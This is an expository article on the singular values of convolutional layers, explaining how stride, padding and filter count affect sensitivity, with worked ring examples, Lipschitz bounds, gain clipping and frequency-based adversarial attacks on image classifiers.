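# How stride, padding and number of filters shape what a convolutional layer is sensitive to

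## The convolutional layer as a matrix

A convolutional neural network, used mostly on images, has many layers that apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, across their input. Such networks classify photographs accurately, but a change too faint for a person to notice can make them give a wrong answer. Whether a layer amplifies or shrinks a faint change depends partly on the weights, which the network learns in training, and partly on choices an engineer makes before training: how far the filters move at each step (stride), what values they meet beyond the edge of the image (padding), and how many filters there are. Writing the layer as a matrix makes the effect of these choices easier to see than the usual picture of a filter sliding over an image does.

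The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of channels, which are grids of numbers of equal size. A colour photograph has red, green and blue channels, while channels deeper in the network hold more abstract features. A filter is a block of weights with k × k entries for each of the C input channels. The layer places the filter over a window of the input, multiplies each weight by the number under it, adds up the Ck² products and writes the sum at one position of the output. It then moves the filter and repeats this with the same weights. Each filter produces one output channel, so a layer with M filters has M output channels. This operation is technically cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first, but the difference doesn't matter when the network learns its own filters, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*.

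The stride S is the distance between neighbouring positions of the filter. It is more useful here to follow Dumoulin and Visin and think of a stride-2 layer as computing everything a stride-1 layer would, then keeping only every second result in each direction. Padding determines what happens where the filter hangs over the edge of the image. With no padding, the filter stops at the edge and the output shrinks. Zero padding surrounds the image with zeros, and wrap-around padding treats opposite edges as if they were joined. With p zeros on each side, a k × k filter turns an input of side i into an output of side ⌊(i + 2p − k)/S⌋ + 1, so a 3 × 3 filter at stride 2 with one ring of zeros turns 5 × 5 pixels into 3 × 3. Practical networks mostly use zeros. Theorists prefer wrap-around padding because it makes every position alike, and Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of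 Convolutional Layers*, treat it as an approximation to the layers people use. Under wrap-around padding, an input of SN × SN pixels gives an output of N × N.

A layer also adds a constant (the bias) to each output channel and then applies a nonlinearity, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias cancels in any difference between two outputs. The nonlinearity matters a good deal, and we discuss it when we combine layers into a network.

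The remaining operation is linear, because every output number is a weighted sum of input numbers. If the input and the output are each written as one long column, the weights form a matrix that maps the first to the second, called the layer matrix. Dumoulin and Visin write it out for a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 image without padding. The input has sixteen numbers and the output four, so the matrix is 4 × 16. Each row holds the same nine weights, shifted to different positions, and seven zeros. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) gives the general size as MN² rows and CS²N² columns, for M filters, C input channels, stride S and an N × N output per filter. A layer with 64 input channels of 56 × 56 pixels, 64 filters of 3 × 3 and stride 1 has 36,864 weights, but its layer matrix has about 40 billion entries,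 nearly all of them zero.

### Gains, null space and what sensitivity means

Every matrix has a set of characteristic input directions, at right angles to one another, which it sends to output directions that are again at right angles. These are its right singular vectors. Along each of them the matrix does nothing but stretch or shrink, and the factor by which it does so is the gain (the textbook name is singular value). Write A for the layer matrix, v₁, v₂, … for the directions and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … for the gains. For any change r in the input, the size of the change in the output follows from

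‖Ar‖² = σ₁²(v₁·r)² + σ₂²(v₂·r)² + …

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The largest gain σ₁ is the operator norm of the matrix, and no change can grow by more than that factor. Directions with gain zero span the null space, the set of input changes that leave the layer's output exactly as it was. Between these ends there are usually many low-gain directions, along which a change survives in principle but comes out very small.

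The layer's input sensitivity is the full list of gains, each with its input direction. A single number cannot describe it, because the gain depends on the direction of the change. Random noise with no preferred direction is multiplied, on average, by the root mean square of the gains (zeros included), while a deliberately chosen change can be multiplied by as much as the largest gain, the operator norm.

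The squared gains of a matrix add up to the sum of the squares of its entries. With wrap-around padding, this total is N² times the sum of the squared filter weights. For a given output size, rearranging the weights within a filter therefore changes only how the total is distributed over the directions, not the total itself.

### Four pixels in a ring

The smallest useful example has one dimension, one channel and four pixels, x₁ to x₄, with the filter (1, 1), which adds two neighbours. With stride 1 and wrap-around padding the last window joins x₄ to x₁, and the layer matrix is

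```
1 1 0 0
0 1 1 0
0 0 1 1
1 0 0 1
```

The matrix has gains 2, √2, √2 and 0. It doubles the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2, 2), and no input grows by a larger factor. It turns the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) into four zeros, so adding any multiple of that signal to the input leaves the output unchanged. The squared gains add up to 8, which is the number of positions, 4, times the sum of the squared filter weights, 1² + 1². The next section explains how to find the gains of a general filter with a Fourier transform.

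Two different matrices are called "the" matrix of a convolution. One is the layer matrix, and the other is the patch matrix, which has M rows and Ck² columns and maps a single window to the M outputs at one position. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues, 2022) calls these two views the signal map and the window map, respectively. In the same four-pixel example, the patch matrix for the filter (1, 1) is a single row whose only nonzero gain is √2, while the layer matrix has a largest gain of 2.

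The gap comes from overlapping windows. A convolution first copies each window of the image into a column, then multiplies each column by the patch matrix. *Parseval Networks* (2017) describes the layer this way, with an "unfolding" step first. When windows overlap, this first step copies some pixels more than once. On the ring at stride 1, each pixel lies in two windows, so the copying alone lengthens every signal by a factor of √2, and the patch matrix then lengthens the constant signal by another √2 at every position. In a two-dimensional layer with wrap-around padding and stride 1, each pixel lies in k² windows, so the copying lengthens every signal by a factor of k. The operator norm of the layer matrix is therefore between one and k times that of the patch matrix, or up to 3 times for the common 3 × 3 filter. Senderovich and colleagues credit Singla and Feizi with proving an upper bound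 of this kind.

A layer's place in that range depends on whether neighbouring windows agree, which the patch matrix does not show. Dividing the filter by √2 gives the patch matrix a single gain of 1, but the layer matrix on the ring then has gains √2, 1, 1 and 0. Achour and colleagues explain this geometrically: copying the windows scales all lengths by the same factor, and the patch matrix may preserve lengths on the part of its input that it keeps, but the two steps together may not scale all lengths equally. Earlier work often used the patch matrix because it is small. Yoshida and Miyato, for example, penalised its largest gain in place of the operator norm. Sedghi and colleagues call this a useful heuristic and add that the two numbers are "often quite different".

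Null spaces differ even more. The patch (1, −1) is in the null space of the patch matrix (1, 1), but the change (1, −1, 0, 0) on the ring passes through the layer at its full size. The window over the first two pixels gives 0, while the windows on either side each contain one of those pixels and give −1 and 1. When windows overlap, a change that gives 0 in one window may still affect the outputs of neighbouring windows.

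### Counting rows and columns

The layer matrix maps CS²N² input values to MN² output values. If M < CS², there are fewer outputs than inputs, so the matrix has a null space of at least (CS² − M)N² dimensions whatever the weights are, and the layer loses the part of the input that lies in it. If M ≥ CS², a layer with no null space is possible, though the weights may still produce one.

This rule depends on the square of the stride and not on filter size. A layer with stride 2 and as many filters as input channels has M = C and CS² = 4C, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions lie in the null space. With twice as many filters as channels, this minimum falls to one half. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, starts with 96 filters of 11 × 11 on three colour channels at stride 4. Its first patch matrix is 96 × 363, so it loses at least 267 dimensions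 of every window. The layer as a whole need not lose any, because its 96 filters exceed CS² = 48.

The rule assumes that the output has side N when the input has side SN. A layer without padding has fewer outputs and can lose more dimensions. In Dumoulin and Visin's 4 × 4 example, the stride is 1 and M = C, but the layer maps sixteen inputs to four outputs, so it loses at least twelve dimensions.

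The ring shows each of these effects separately. In one dimension the square drops out, and the comparison is between M and CS.

| Filters | Stride | Edge | Gains | Null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | wrap-around | 2, √2, √2, 0 | 1 dimension |
| (1, 1) | 1 | a zero after x₄ | 1.88, 1.53, 1.00, 0.35 | none |
| (1, 1) | 1 | no padding | 1.85, 1.41, 0.77 | 1 dimension |
| (1, 1) | 2 | wrap-around | √2, √2 | 2 dimensions |
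| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | wrap-around | 2, 2, 2, 2 | none |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | wrap-around | √2, √2, √2, √2 | none |

In the first row, the layer has enough outputs to avoid a null space (M = CS = 1), but its weights produce one anyway. Adding a single zero at the end of the line removes it. The last window now holds x₄ and a zero, so the alternating signal, which used to vanish, comes out as (0, 0, 0, −1), with half its original norm. The direction with the lowest gain still alternates in sign but fades towards the padded end, roughly (1, −0.88, 0.65, −0.35), and the layer shrinks it to about a third of its norm. The zero therefore makes the layer invertible, although the practical difference may be slight for a small perturbation. Without any padding, there are only three windows for four pixels, and the alternating signal vanishes again.

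At stride 2 the layer keeps x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄ and drops the other two sums. The constant signal grows by a factor of √2 instead of 2. The stride-1 layer passed the change (1, −1, 0, 0) at full size through the neighbouring windows. Stride 2 removes those windows, so this change is now in the null space, as is (0, 0, 1, −1). Since the windows no longer overlap, the layer matrix has the same gains as the patch matrix, with each gain appearing once per position.

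A second filter, (1, −1), which subtracts neighbours, responds to exactly the changes that the first one loses. At stride 1 the two together give every direction a gain of 2. At stride 2 the layer matrix is square, 4 × 4, and every gain is √2. At both strides, the layer is equally sensitive to every direction. Adding a filter does not guarantee this. A second filter of (2, 2) would also double the number of rows, but the alternating signal would still come out as zeros, and the constant signal at stride 1 would grow by a factor of more than 4. The number of filters limits how much of the input a layer can keep, but how much it does keep also depends on the filter weights, which are set by training or by a designer.

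### From one layer to a network

The large gains matter because of adversarial perturbations, small input changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one for every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Their experiments on handwritten digits show how much the direction of the change matters. In a small network with two hidden layers (not a convolutional one), adversarial changes of about 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

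To bound what such a change can do to a whole network one needs its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change that the function allows anywhere. For a single linear layer this is the operator norm. For layers in sequence the constants multiply, because each layer can at most stretch what the one before has handed on. The ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it contributes a factor of 1, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) notes, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each window, does not increase distances either when its windows do not overlap. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the result for a network of L layers whose activations all have this property:

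Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ ‖A₁‖ · ‖A₂‖ · … · ‖A_L‖

where ‖A_ℓ‖ is the operator norm of the ℓ-th layer matrix. A small product is a guarantee, and certified robustness builds on it. A large product proves nothing, and Szegedy and colleagues said so when they introduced the bound. They computed it layer by layer for AlexNet and got 2.75 for the first convolution, between 7 and 11 for the other four, and between 3 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The eight numbers multiply to about 790,000. The first of them may be too low: the formula they printed for strided layers gives ¼ for a layer that merely keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, and the operator norm of that layer is 1.

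The bound is loose mainly because the worst directions of successive layers seldom line up. On the ring, let the filter (1, 1) feed a second layer with the filter (1, −1), both at stride 1. Each has operator norm 2, so the bound is 4. But the first layer amplifies the constant signal most, which the second sends to zero, and it removes the alternating signal, which the second would amplify most. Together they compute x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄ and so on, with operator norm 2. A ReLU between them can lower this norm, for example to √3 if it keeps only two neighbouring entries, but can never raise it. An activation that can flip signs could raise it. The absolute value, with a separate bias at each position, could turn a constant change into an alternating one between the layers and reach the full 4. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the looseness to the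 fact that the product holds for every activation that does not expand distances, so it does not take into account that the slope of a ReLU is never negative.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated how far the product can exceed the exact constant. The two are equal only if every activation layer carries the top output direction of one layer onto the top input direction of the next. If those directions were random, and if each layer's largest gain far exceeded its second, the product would be too high by a factor of about π at every activation layer, or nearly 100 for five linear layers. Trained layers don't fully meet either condition, so these factors are closer to a best case for how much a sharper bound could improve on the product than to a measurement. Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with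 two layers, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, computes it exactly for networks built from piecewise linear parts, but the running time is exponential in the worst case.

The product of these constants can grow quickly with depth. In a residual network, where each block adds its input to its output, Luo and colleagues bound a block's Lipschitz constant by 1 plus that of its inner branch. If each inner branch has a constant of 1, sixteen blocks give a bound of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This product can't be computed for vision transformers, because self-attention, the operation that lets image patches exchange information, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

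Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose the product bound is. Near almost any image, a ReLU network is a linear map whose operator norm one can compute, and the largest such norm over many images is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In a toy problem with two input dimensions, this lower bound was 135.8 over the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the whole input square, while the product bound was 389.1. For the 50-layer residual network ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, the product bound was around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached some 40 orders of magnitude. Training raises both bounds; in a small fully connected network, each grew more than sixtyfold. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true value for inputs that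 resemble the data. For the smaller ResNet-18, they mixed the thousand images with the largest local norms, and the norms at these mixtures were less than twice those at ordinary images. This is decent evidence about the region near photographs, but it does not rule out larger norms elsewhere.

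## Stride 1 with wrap-around padding: the exact gains of a layer

With stride 1 and wrap-around padding, a Fourier transform gives all the gains of a layer exactly. Sedghi and colleagues proved this for any number of channels. The result holds because a filter can make a wave stronger or weaker and shift it sideways, but cannot change its frequency.

### One filter

Take a ring of N pixels, x₀ to x_{N−1}, and a filter with weights w₀, w₁, …, w_{k−1}. The layer computes

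y_j = w₀x_j + w₁x_{j+1} + … + w_{k−1}x_{j+k−1}

and position N is position 0 again. Each row of the layer matrix is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry moving round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

Now let the input be a wave that completes u cycles around the ring. In complex notation this is x_j = ω^{uj} with ω = e^{2πi/N}, and its real part is an ordinary cosine. Moving p pixels along the ring multiplies the wave by ω^{up}, so the output is

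y_j = (w₀ + w₁ω^u + w₂ω^{2u} + …) · ω^{uj}

The bracket doesn't depend on j. It is a single complex number, the Fourier transform of the filter at frequency u. Its magnitude, the filter's frequency response, is the factor by which the wave grows or shrinks, and its angle determines how far the wave shifts. The N waves, one for each u from 0 to N − 1, are at right angles to one another. The output waves are too, so the layer's gains are the N magnitudes.

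The four-pixel ring with the filter (1, 1) confirms this. Here ω = i, and 1 + i^u takes the values 2, 1 + i, 0 and 1 − i, whose magnitudes are 2, √2, 0 and √2. These are the gains found earlier from the matrix.

In two dimensions a wave has u cycles in one direction and v in the other, and a filter with weights K_{pq} has the gain

|Σ K_{pq} ω^{up+vq}|

where the sum runs over the k × k weights. One filter on an N × N image thus has N² gains. For a 3 × 3 filter that averages its window (nine weights of 1/9) the gain is |(1 + 2cos(2πu/N)) · (1 + 2cos(2πv/N))|/9. The filter leaves constant brightness unchanged and removes stripes that repeat every three pixels. Finer stripes, which alternate from one pixel to the next, survive at a third of their strength. Even a plain average, then, doesn't shrink waves more and more as they get finer.

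### Several channels

With C input channels and M filters, each pair of an input channel d and an output channel c has its own k × k weights and its own Fourier transform. Put the same wave into every input channel, with strength a_d in channel d. These strengths may be complex, which allows the wave to sit at a different offset in each channel. Output channel c then contains the same wave with strength

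b_c = P_{c1}a₁ + P_{c2}a₂ + … + P_{cC}a_C

where P_{cd} is the transform of the weights from d to c at that frequency. The layer thus acts on each frequency (u, v) through a small M × C matrix P(u,v), and different frequencies never mix. Describing the input and output by their waves instead of their pixels preserves all lengths (after a suitable scaling), so it leaves the gains unchanged, but it splits the layer matrix into N² separate blocks. The gains of the layer are the gains of all these blocks taken together.

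By the same argument, each characteristic input direction is a wave of one frequency with a fixed mix of channels. In a first layer that takes colour photographs as input, one such direction might be diagonal stripes that raise red where they lower blue. With 1 × 1 filters, the block equals the patch matrix at every frequency, so the gain depends only on the mix of channels. With a single input channel there is nothing to mix, so the gain depends only on the frequency. For example, with the two filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) on the ring, the squared gain at frequency u is |1 + i^u|² + |1 − i^u|² = 4, so all four gains are 2.

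Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended the argument to several layers in a row with no nonlinearity between them. The blocks for each frequency multiply, so the characteristic directions of the whole stack are still single waves. This remains true with the skip connections of a residual network and, once training is over, with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each channel). This is why, in the earlier example, two layers on the ring, each with operator norm 2, had a combined norm of 2 and not 4. The first layer's gains at the four frequencies are 2, √2, 0, √2 and the second's are 0, √2, 2, √2, so the products are 0, 2, 0, 2. The argument fails if there is a ReLU between the layers, because it turns one wave into a mixture of frequencies. With a stride above 1, each characteristic direction combines a few frequencies.

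### Repeated gains

Because the weights are real, the blocks at opposite frequencies (u, v) and (−u, −v) are complex conjugates and have the same gains. In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) treated the image as one long ring and concluded that, for layers with one input or one output channel, all gains except at most two have a duplicate. In two dimensions, the formula above allows four exceptions when N is even: constant brightness, horizontal stripes and vertical stripes that alternate pixel by pixel, and the checkerboard. A single filter on a 32 × 32 image therefore has 1,024 gains but at most 514 distinct values.

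The filter's size restricts the gains more tightly. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights to set all 1,024 gains, and a 1 × 1 filter has one weight, so all its gains are equal. A small filter also can't single out one frequency, because its response changes only gradually from one frequency to the next. Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3 × 3 layers to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave in a 32 × 32 input, and the layers responded strongly to waves of similar frequency too.

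### Computing the gains

Sedghi and colleagues compute all the gains in two lines of Python. The first applies a fast Fourier transform to the weights, and the second finds the gains of each block. For an N × N input with C channels and a layer with C filters, this takes on the order of N²C²(C + log N) operations, while working directly on the layer matrix takes on the order of (N²C)³. With 64 channels of 56 × 56 pixels, that is roughly 10⁹ operations instead of 8 × 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors.

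This can still be slow if it has to run throughout training. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, timed it on the 17 convolutions larger than 1 × 1 in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Computing only the largest gain of each block took between 0.9 and 15.8 seconds per layer on one graphics processor. They proposed an upper bound instead, which takes at most 0.034 seconds to compute. They rearrange the filter weights into a matrix in four ways (one gives the patch matrix), take the smallest of the four operator norms and multiply it by k. The bound was 28.9 for the first layer, where the exact norm was 15.9, and at most about 1.6 times the exact norm for the other layers.

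*LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) gives a newer method that computes the exact gains without the fast Fourier transform. It uses local Fourier analysis, a technique from the study of solvers for differential equations, to build the block for each frequency directly. Each block is a sum of the k² weight matrices (nine for a 3 × 3 filter), each multiplied by the phase ω^{up+vq} for its position in the window. The work per frequency doesn't depend on the size of the image, so the log N term disappears and the total grows as N²C³.

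In their timings, with 16 channels and 16 processor cores, the saving was modest at ordinary image sizes:

| Image side | Gains computed | Fast Fourier transform | Local Fourier analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.05 million | 2.51 s | 2.30 s |
| 1,024 | 16.8 million | 38.0 s | 33.0 s |
| 4,096 | 268 million | 596 s | 520 s |
| 16,384 | 4.29 billion | 181 min | 125 min |

Both methods spend most of their time on a shared step, finding the gains of the blocks. This step also accounts for about 50 of the 56 minutes saved in the last row. Van Betteray and colleagues attribute this to the order in which their method leaves the numbers in memory, which suits this step better. The missing logarithm has a limited effect, since C is already much larger than log N in a layer with 64 channels or more. The frequencies are independent of each other, so the work is easy to divide among many processors.

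All of these methods assume wrap-around padding and only approximate a layer padded with zeros.

### The gains of trained networks

Sedghi and colleagues applied their method to the official pretrained ResNet V2, a residual network for photographs, and plotted the gains of every convolution larger than 1 × 1. The layers closest to the input had the largest operator norms, and the gains of the first layer were much larger than those of the rest. Most layers had at least 10,000 gains of 1 or more. A layer with 64 channels of 56 × 56 pixels has 200,704 gains, so 10,000 would be about 5% of them. Thousands of independent patterns of input change can therefore pass through such a layer without being weakened.

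High gains may not be concentrated near the input in every network. In the ResNet-18 that Singla and Feizi measured, the first layer had an operator norm of 15.9 and most others were between 3.8 and 10, but the second-to-last convolution reached 17.6. The first layer's value is for stride 1, although the actual layer uses stride 2.

Batch normalisation makes it hard to compare the sizes of gains between layers. During training, it shifts and scales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images, then multiplies it by a learned scale. If it directly follows a convolution, doubling all the convolution's weights doubles every gain but leaves the normalised output practically unchanged. In that case, the ratios between a layer's gains are more informative than their absolute sizes.

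### Clipping the gains during training

To limit the gains, Sedghi and colleagues replace every gain above a chosen limit with the limit, keep all the directions, and transform the blocks back into filter weights. The result is the closest matrix to the original whose gains are all within the limit. It is still a convolution, but its filters may be as large as the image. The method therefore keeps only the original k × k weights and sets the others to zero, which can push some gains above the limit again. Alternating the two steps for long enough would produce a k × k filter within the limit. In practice, one round often came close, and they ran further rounds as training continued.

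Clipping gives both gains in a repeated pair the same limit, so it never separates them. Repeated gains therefore don't explain why methods of this kind can fail, although Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues present them as a reason. In wrap-around layers the error arises when the method cuts the filters back to size, while with other kinds of padding the Fourier blocks are already inexact. The algorithm that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose avoids both problems by adjusting the weights directly until the largest gain falls to the limit, then moving on to the next largest. They tested four combinations of padding, filter size and stride in a small network with one convolution, and of the methods they compared, only theirs reached the limit in all four.

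In their main experiment, Sedghi and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Without clipping, the network's convolutions had operator norms between 2.5 and 2.8, and the network misclassified 6.2% of the test images. Clipping every 100 training steps gave the following errors.

| Limit on the gains | Test error |
|---|---|
| none | 6.2% |
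| 1.0 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% |

Limits of 2.5 and 3.0 made little difference, as one would expect. With a limit of 0.1, every convolution should shrink its input at least tenfold, yet the network still classified 93.3% of the images correctly. Batch normalisation may explain this, since it can scale the signal back up after each convolution. For the same reason, a limit of 0.5 on each convolution doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant of the network unless one also limits the scaling in the normalisation steps.

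To separate the two effects, Sedghi and colleagues trained the network without batch normalisation under 150 combinations of clipping limit, learning rate, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Clipping improved the best result and made the error depend less on the other settings. Clipping also helped in a similar series with batch normalisation, so neither technique makes the other redundant. Clipping the patch matrix at a limit of 0.2 reached the same best accuracy as clipping the exact gains, so the improvement in accuracy is not evidence that the exact gains matter more than the patch matrix. The exact method did run about 25% faster when both methods clipped at every step. All of these errors were measured on ordinary test images, not attacked ones.

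### Attacks with a single frequency

If the characteristic directions of convolutional layers are waves, an attacker who knows only that a network is convolutional knows what a damaging change may look like. Tsuzuku and Sato used this idea in the Single Fourier Attack, which adds the same single wave to every colour channel of every image. The attacker chooses only the wave's frequency. To find an effective one, the attacker tries different frequencies on a batch of images and counts how often the predicted class changes. This requires no access to the weights or the training data.

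On CIFAR-10, the best wave altered 51% to 82% of the predictions of four networks while changing each pixel by at most 10/255 of the brightness range. Random noise within the same bound altered 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used one wave for four networks and altered 35% to 50% of predictions, against 8% to 12% for noise. Earlier perturbations that other researchers had optimised using a network's weights altered 46% to 65%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the attack altered at most 0.4% of predictions for three of the four networks.

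Two comparisons connect these results with convolution. Setting a single pixel to full brightness altered almost no predictions, although on a CIFAR-10 image this change has about the same Euclidean length as the wave. A fully connected network with two hidden layers, whose structure does not favour waves, showed no comparable weak frequencies on most datasets. The second comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of network also differ in depth and accuracy.

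The theorem explains why the damaging patterns are waves, but the trained weights determine which waves do damage. On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones, while on other datasets they were most sensitive to different frequencies. The theorem covers only linear layers, so the attack's success on whole networks is an experimental finding.

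Clipping the gains is an obvious defence against such waves. Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, tested it against the attack, along with a cheaper method of their own and two standard penalties on large weights. Absum penalises the absolute value of the sum of each filter's weights, which is the filter's response at frequency zero. Their reasoning was that a layer after a ReLU receives no negative numbers, so a constant positive input is a more realistic worst case than one with alternating signs. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under waves of 10/255, gave these accuracies:

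| Method | Average over all frequencies | Worst frequency | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 0.5 | 85.6% | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| Absum | 79.1% | 53.9% | 89.7% |
| Weight decay (penalty on squared weights) | 69.1% | 11.4% | 94.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 66.4% | 15.6% | 93.4% |

Clipping gave by far the best protection, but its ordinary accuracy was about six points lower than that of weight decay. Sedghi and colleagues had found that clipping raised ordinary accuracy with the same limit and dataset but a different network. Kanai and colleagues chose the strength of each method for its average accuracy under attack and ran each setting once. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy at the worst frequency was 60.4% with weight decay, 62.9% with clipping and 73.7% with Absum. Absum restricts the response at only one frequency, so the linear analysis doesn't explain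 why it helps against waves of other frequencies.

Clipping also changed which frequencies the networks were most vulnerable to. Kanai and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, which uses a network's gradients to search for the most damaging change to an image within a bound. The changes it found were mostly high-frequency for the networks with the standard penalties, mostly low-frequency for the clipped network, and not strongly weighted toward either for the Absum network. People notice coarse, low-frequency patterns more easily than fine ones, so attacks on a clipped network may be easier to see.

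Attacks made on one network often work on another, and the evidence is mixed on whether clipping helps against them. Kanai and colleagues made changes of up to 4/255 on substitute networks and applied them to the CIFAR-10 networks. The clipped network classified 48.9% of the images correctly, and an unregularised one 15.9%. On SVHN, the clipped network did worse, with 46.4% against 54.4%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that lowering the Lipschitz constants of several networks made each one more robust by itself but made attacks transfer between them more often. Unlike the accuracy figures from Kanai and colleagues, his transfer rate counts only attacks that have already fooled the first network. A clipped network could therefore be harder to fool overall, even if the attacks that do fool it transfer more easily to similar networks.

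Clipping added little protection against an attacker with full access to the weights. Kanai and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, and measured robust accuracy under projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.7% with clipping and 48.8% without any added regularisation. The clipping limit was 10, the loosest of the five they considered, so it may rarely have taken effect. With the same limit on MNIST and changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, clipping lowered robust accuracy from 84.9% to 76.9%. Absum raised it to 90.8%, but without adversarial training it gave no protection against this attack either.

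## Stride 2 in ResNet-50: which pixels and frequencies are merged or skipped

The Fourier method of the previous section works for filters that move one pixel at a time, but many layers use larger steps. ResNet-50 halves the height and width of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph five times, down to 7 × 7, once with max-pooling and four times with stride-2 convolutions. A small rearrangement of the input makes the Fourier method work for these convolutions too.

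### Sorting the pixels into grids

Take a ring of SN pixels and one filter that moves S pixels at a time. Output j is

y_j = w₀x_{Sj} + w₁x_{Sj+1} + … + w_{k−1}x_{Sj+k−1}

At stride 2, the even-numbered weights (w₀, w₂, …) multiply only even-numbered pixels, and the odd-numbered weights (w₁, w₃, …) multiply only odd-numbered ones. We can therefore split the pixels into an even grid (x₀, x₂, …) and an odd grid (x₁, x₃, …) and treat the grids as two channels, each filtered by its matching weights. When the original filter moves two pixels, the new filters move one place on their grids, so the result is a stride-1 layer with twice as many input channels.

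Senderovich and colleagues proved that this works for images, with any number of channels and any stride that divides the side of the image. Sorting the pixels only reorders the columns of the layer matrix, so the gains stay the same. For four pixels at stride 2, Senderovich and colleagues give the matrix on the left, and sorting its columns gives the one on the right:

```
a b c d        a c b d
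c d a b        c a d b
```

Each half of the right-hand matrix is circulant, so it is an ordinary stride-1 convolution on two pixels.

In two dimensions there are S² grids, so C input channels become CS². As at stride 1, the layer's gains are those of its blocks. There is one block for each of the N² output frequencies, and each block now has M rows and CS² columns. (The printed theorem attaches the factor S² to the output channels instead of the input channels, but its formula gives the right gains once the two channel labels are swapped.) There are S² times fewer blocks than at stride 1, but each is S² times wider, so the calculation takes about as much computation as before. Achour and colleagues nevertheless knew of no practical way to compute all the gains of a strided layer, and in their experiments they found only the smallest and the largest by iteration.

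In *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) use the same rearrangement to bound the operator norm without a Fourier transform. They treat the rearranged weights as a four-dimensional array and find the largest value they can get by multiplying it by one unit vector along each dimension. The operator norm lies between this value and ⌈k/S⌉ times it. For 7 × 7 filters, the factor is 7 at stride 1 and 4 at stride 2. For 1 × 1 filters it is 1, so the bound is exact.

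### Why the grids amount to aliasing

On a ring of SN pixels, waves with u, u + N, u + 2N, … cycles have the same values at every S-th pixel. A stride of S keeps only the outputs at those pixels, so the waves become indistinguishable. This merging of frequencies is called aliasing. In two dimensions, S² input frequencies merge into each output frequency, or four at stride 2.

The grids and the merged frequencies describe the same block. In one dimension, with one channel and one filter, let G_q be the Fourier transform of the small filter on grid q at output frequency u. The block is the row G₀, …, G_{S−1}, so its gain is the root of the summed squares |G_q|². The original filter's response at u + mN cycles is

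H_m = Σ_q ω^{(u+mN)q} G_q, with ω = e^{2πi/(SN)}

Apart from a fixed phase for each grid, this is itself a Fourier transform of length S, so the squares |H_m|² add up to S times the squares |G_q|². The gain is therefore the root of the summed squared responses, divided by √S. In two dimensions the divisor is S:

gain = √(|H₁|² + |H₂|² + … + |H_{S²}|²) / S

The formula divides by S because the output has only 1/S² as many positions as the input. A single wave with response H₁ therefore comes out at |H₁|/S times its original length. But the merged waves all produce the same output wave, so an input that contains them in the right proportions gets the full gain in the formula. The other S² − 1 independent combinations cancel exactly, so they lie in the null space.

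On the four-pixel ring, the filter (1, 1) has responses of magnitude 2, √2, 0 and √2 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles. Stride 2 merges 0 cycles with 2, and 1 with 3. The gains for these pairs are √(4 + 0)/√2 and √(2 + 2)/√2, which both equal √2 and match the gains of the matrix. The signal (1, −1, −1, 1) mixes the waves with 1 and 3 cycles. At stride 1 the output is (0, −2, 0, 2), which has a larger norm than the input, but stride 2 keeps only the two zeros.

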